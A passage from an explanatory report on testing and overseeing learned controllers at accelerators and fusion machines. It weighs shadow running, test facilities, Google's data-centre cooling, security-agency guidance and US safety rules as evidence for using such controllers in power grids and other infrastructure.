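In shadow running, the policy receives live measurements and calculates commands, but another controller runs the machine. It takes almost no extra machine time, because a policy can shadow other people's experiments for months. Engineers could have compared the commands that Sonker and colleagues' policy calculated from live profiles with those it calculated from smoothed ones. They might then have found the observation mismatch before shot 203022. Shadow running would not have exposed the bug in shot 191611, which appeared only when the beams carried out the policy's commands.

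Each early stage of testing on the real machine can miss certain problems. Low power limits the harm, but a weak beam behaves differently from a strong one. Short windows at the end of a shot take little time from other experimenters, but the coil on EAST took two seconds to overload, so a half-second test would have missed it. Char and colleagues sensibly widened the controller's authority by testing power and torque separately, and a natural next step would have been to test both together at modest pressure.

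Before each stage, a team should decide how many trials it will run and which failures would stop it from going further. Otherwise the team can easily explain away a bad shot as a bug and move the policy to the next stage anyway. Even if the bug is real, the team has to build a new trial record for the fixed version.

Before promoting a controller, the team also needs to know exactly which version ran. For policies that train on the accelerator, Santamaria Garcia recommends a registry that stores each policy with its training history and the constants that scale its inputs. The same network will issue different commands if those constants change. A new version should take over only after passing set tests, and operators need a way to return to the old one. Returning to the old policy doesn't undo changes in the accelerator, so after a long gap the team should shadow-run the old version before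 giving it control again.

### The case for a test accelerator

Most accelerators are too busy for thousands of trials. At Santamaria Garcia's limit of about 1,000 control steps a day, a machine could run about 100 ten-step trials a day, so 3,000 trials would take about a month of beam time. Few user facilities would give up a month to test one version of one policy, but a dedicated test machine could.

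SLAC held a workshop on dedicated AI/ML test facilities from 15 to 17 July 2026. In its *Request for One-Page Submissions on the Dedicated AI/ML Test Facilities Workshop* (2026), SLAC noted that no document had yet set out what a fully AI-integrated accelerator would need, from its control system and computing to its rules for access. It asked participants for ideas towards a white paper that would do so. The organisers also wanted to examine what fusion machines need and how much of this accelerators need too.

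The features Santamaria Garcia wants for the facility would address several of the six mismatches. The machine would check that each requested action matched the one applied, put synchronised timestamps on commands and measurements, and let researchers replay an experiment in simulation. It would start each test from a reproducible state and automatically compare the policy with a conventional controller, a comparison Char and colleagues had no time to make. Staff could also deliberately disconnect sensors, delay readings and clip commands, at a beam power too low to cause damage.

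xLight is developing an accelerator to supply extreme ultraviolet light to chip factories, and Pierce (2026), in *AI/ML Needs for a Commercial EUV Light Source*, says the machine must operate autonomously. A factory would need evidence of reliability over long periods, which a research trial of a few days can't provide.

A test accelerator could not certify a policy for another machine. Accelerators are rarely built to a standard design, and 3,000 clean trials on one of them bound the policy's failure rate only on that machine. The software that checks commands, the fault tests and the training methods could transfer, but a facility that adopted them would still have to test its own policy in shadow running and at low power.

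## Whether the lessons carry over to other infrastructure

A clean record on an accelerator is very weak evidence about a policy that helps to run a power grid. Any case for using learned controllers in other infrastructure therefore has to rest on the methods of oversight. It could run as follows:

1. Research facilities have overseen learned controllers without serious harm.
2. They did so by identifiable means, such as limits outside the controller, a fallback and an operator who can take over.
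3. Power grids, process plants and commercial reactors can adopt the same means.
4. Similar oversight would therefore work there.

The published trials support the first premise, but they cover little running time. The longest records come from undemanding tasks, such as steadying the beam height at the Advanced Light Source (ALS). On Injector 2, frozen policies ran for about 36 hours in total without an interlock trip. An accelerator-driven reactor could tolerate about one long interruption every nine days. If interruptions came at random, a controller would have to run for 27 days without causing one before engineers could be 95% confident that it met that standard.

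The team at Injector 2 trained its policies at 1% of normal beam power, and the team at KARA used a beam too weak to do damage. Nobody repeated these trials without the safeguards, so the results can't show how much good oversight helped to prevent harm and how much the weak beams did. This matters for a power grid, because its operator can copy an interlock but can't run the grid at 1% of its load for two weeks while a policy learns.

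### What other plants would lack

Research machines have short runs, expert crews, protection systems that are independent of the controller, and few bystanders, and they can tolerate downtime. Other plants would have only some of these advantages.

| Plant | What it would keep | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Trained control-room crews; independent protection of lines and generators | Short runs; tolerance for downtime; few bystanders |
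| Water plant | Some tolerance for downtime, while stored water lasts | Short runs; often a large expert crew; few bystanders |
| Commercial fusion plant | Independent protection; a reaction that stops by itself | Short campaigns; tolerance for downtime; probably a team of physicists on every shift |
| Accelerator-driven reactor | Independent protection; an expert crew | Short runs; tolerance for beam interruptions; a core that needs no cooling after it stops |

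Power grids have long had automatic protection, but it protects equipment better than it protects the supply. On a heavily loaded grid, automatically disconnecting equipment may itself be unsafe. Suppose three parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, carry 80 each. If a controller's mistake disconnects one, the other two have to carry 120 each, and their own protection disconnects them too. Every protective device has worked correctly and no line has burned out, but the customers have no power.

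The third premise is therefore only partly true. Even where a plant can copy every safeguard, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a failure rate that is acceptable in an experiment can be too high for a public service.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a useful comparison because they run day and night. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. On 17 August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was now controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

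Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use within the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

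Google also monitored the system for violations of its limits and kept the cloud program in constant contact with the plant. After a violation, the controls switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could leave AI control at any time.

The operators had asked whether they could stop applying the recommendations by hand, because it took too much effort. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, which would take nearly ten hours to review at two minutes each. Cooling is slow enough for a person to approve every action, but the number of decisions made this impractical. Approving every action of language-model agents in control rooms could become impractical for the same reason.

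Over nine months, the energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% of the earlier level, even though Google had kept the system within a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao did not report how often operators took over or the system broke a limit, so their account is good evidence that the arrangement was practical but much weaker evidence about how often it failed.

Google later worked with the equipment maker Trane on reinforcement learning for the cooling plants of commercial buildings, according to *Energy-Efficient Cooling*. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says that data centres are increasingly using AI for cooling, but warns that the reported savings are not always comparable and may poorly predict savings at other sites. Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells such systems. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* describes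 a September 2026 deployment at Aligned Data Centers as giving operators "insights", which suggests that some customers still want advice. Google doesn't appear to have published an update on whether its own system still works as it did in 2018.

The case for applying these lessons elsewhere is strongest for data-center cooling plants. Temperatures there usually change slowly enough for people to respond, and going back to the old control rules uses some extra energy but keeps the servers cool. Scheduling pumps to fill a water tank is similar, but setting the dose of a treatment chemical is less so, because a mistake could reach the public before anyone noticed it.

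### What security agencies advise

Official advice for infrastructure is more cautious than practice at some research facilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies, from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including dams, water treatment and traffic systems.

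In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise owners to consider first whether existing technology would do the job. If owners do use AI, they should test it away from the working plant, limit how much it actively controls without a human in the loop, and make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also decide in advance how far performance may fall before the plant switches back.

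The agencies recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This approach suits fast controllers better than having operators approve each command, provided the trigger leaves people time to act.

The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They expect such models mostly in business networks, perhaps working on data copied out of the plant, and prefer designs that give AI no lasting access to the control network. The ALS already goes further by letting an agent run operator-approved scripts that move magnets. One reason for the difference is that infrastructure attracts more attackers, who could manipulate a model's data or use prompt injection.

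An owner may also acquire a learned controller unintentionally, because suppliers now build AI into some industrial devices. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose these features and let operators switch them off.

### US rules for accelerators and fusion machines

On 5 August 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE) revised its binding safety rules for accelerators in its programmes. DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026) requires most facilities to analyse their hazards and obtain DOE's approval for a "safety envelope", a set of limits and essential controls. They must also have a process for reviewing changes that could introduce new hazards, and pass a readiness review before operation. If an activity violates the envelope, staff must stop it immediately. If DOE then orders a shutdown, the facility needs its approval to restart. The new order became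 part of Fermilab's contract on 18 August.

The order doesn't mention AI, and it defines essential controls as those that protect workers, the public and the environment. A learned controller that could at worst waste beam time or overheat a magnet might not need DOE approval. The facility would have to review it if it introduced a new accelerator hazard, even if the change were temporary. But the order has no specific rule for a control policy that changes every night, so each facility has to decide when retraining requires a new review. A reasonable test would be whether the existing limits would still prevent harm if the new version issued the worst commands it could.

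Accelerators that could accidentally start a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction need a separate safety programme, and this order's exemptions can't waive that requirement. This would probably matter more to an accelerator-driven reactor than anything in the order about ordinary beam operation.

Commercial fusion machines come under a different regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a rule proposed on 26 February, would license them under the rules for radioactive materials rather than the rules for nuclear power plants. The NRC reasons that fusion reactions stop without intervention when something goes wrong, and that the machine needs no active cooling afterwards to keep radioactive material contained. It expects a credible accident to expose a person off-site to less than about 10 millisieverts. Ten millisieverts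 is about six times the highest dose anyone received in J-PARC's 2013 leak.

Companies have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel, in their designs, or roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram. Applicants would have to describe the machine, their radiation safety procedures (including interlocks), and their arrangements for training, maintenance and tracking radioactive material. Plasma control software isn't listed separately, although the NRC can ask for more information. These requirements are sensible for protecting the public, since a bad controller can't cause a runaway fusion reaction, but they leave the risk of wrecking an expensive machine mostly to the owner.

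The NRC took comments until late May, and CATF, an environmental group, doesn't expect the final rule until 2027. US law requires it by 31 December that year. Many states license radioactive materials themselves, and in June Tennessee became the first with its own rules for fusion machines (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). On 31 August the state announced a licence for Type One Energy (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run*, 2026). The company plans a prototype and then a 400-megawatt plant, which it expects to start up fully by 2034.

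Type One's prototype will be a stellarator, a machine whose external coils produce nearly all of the twisted magnetic field that confines the plasma. It needs no large current in the plasma, so it largely avoids the disruptions that make tokamaks hard to control. Much of what was learned in the tokamak trials about taking back control of an unstable plasma may therefore matter less there.

### The case for wider autonomy

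Keeping people in charge also has drawbacks. Even a highly trained crew could not restore an accelerator-driven reactor's beam within seconds of a cavity failure. People also make errors of judgement, as the restart at J-PARC showed, so a learned controller doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

The need for speed is a reason to automate control, but not enough reason to use a learned controller. Haj Tahar and colleagues argue for learning because the beam's response in Injector 2 depends on the number of turns and the active resonators, so a fixed response matrix works only near the conditions in which engineers measured it. But their own policies also needed retraining for each configuration. A separate matrix for each configuration might handle much of the same task and would be easier to check.

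Staffing may be the more persuasive reason for using learned controllers elsewhere. Du and colleagues observe that scientists spend a growing share of their attention on setup, calibration and recovery from familiar faults, and they want agents to take over this routine work. For a small water utility that can't staff every site overnight, the alternative to a learned controller may be a simple automatic one with nobody watching. A learned controller that detected a slow leak and alerted someone could improve safety without controlling any valves.

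### The case for restraint

Infrastructure has to survive rare events, which are the hardest to train for. The agencies warn that industrial data often lack safety-related edge cases. If a severe storm hit a grid once in 20 years, engineers would need to see a controller get through 59 such storms without a failure, which would take 1,180 years, to be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 20. They would have to rely instead on simulated storms, which are imperfect, and on a fallback that they can analyse without waiting for a storm.

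Failures at many sites can also coincide. If 100 sites have controllers that each fail on 1% of days, and the failures are independent, ten or more sites will fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If instead all the sites run the same model and a shared flaw causes every failure, all 100 will fail together about once in 100 days. Both cases average one failed site a day, but a grid with only enough reserve to cover one site could not cover 100. Research facilities have little experience of this because they mostly train separate policies for separate machines. Operators could reduce the risk by updating a few sites at a time and using a fallback that doesn't depend on the shared model, though staggered updates wouldn't reveal a flaw that appeared only in a rare storm.

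CISA and its partners also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that people need when it fails. If a reliable controller needs a person to take over once every two years, and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face a real takeover about once in ten years, and some operators will never face one. The agencies recommend teaching staff to check a system's output against other sensors and their own senses. Regular manual shifts would also help. One a month would give each crew two or three a year, and managers could schedule them when demand is low.
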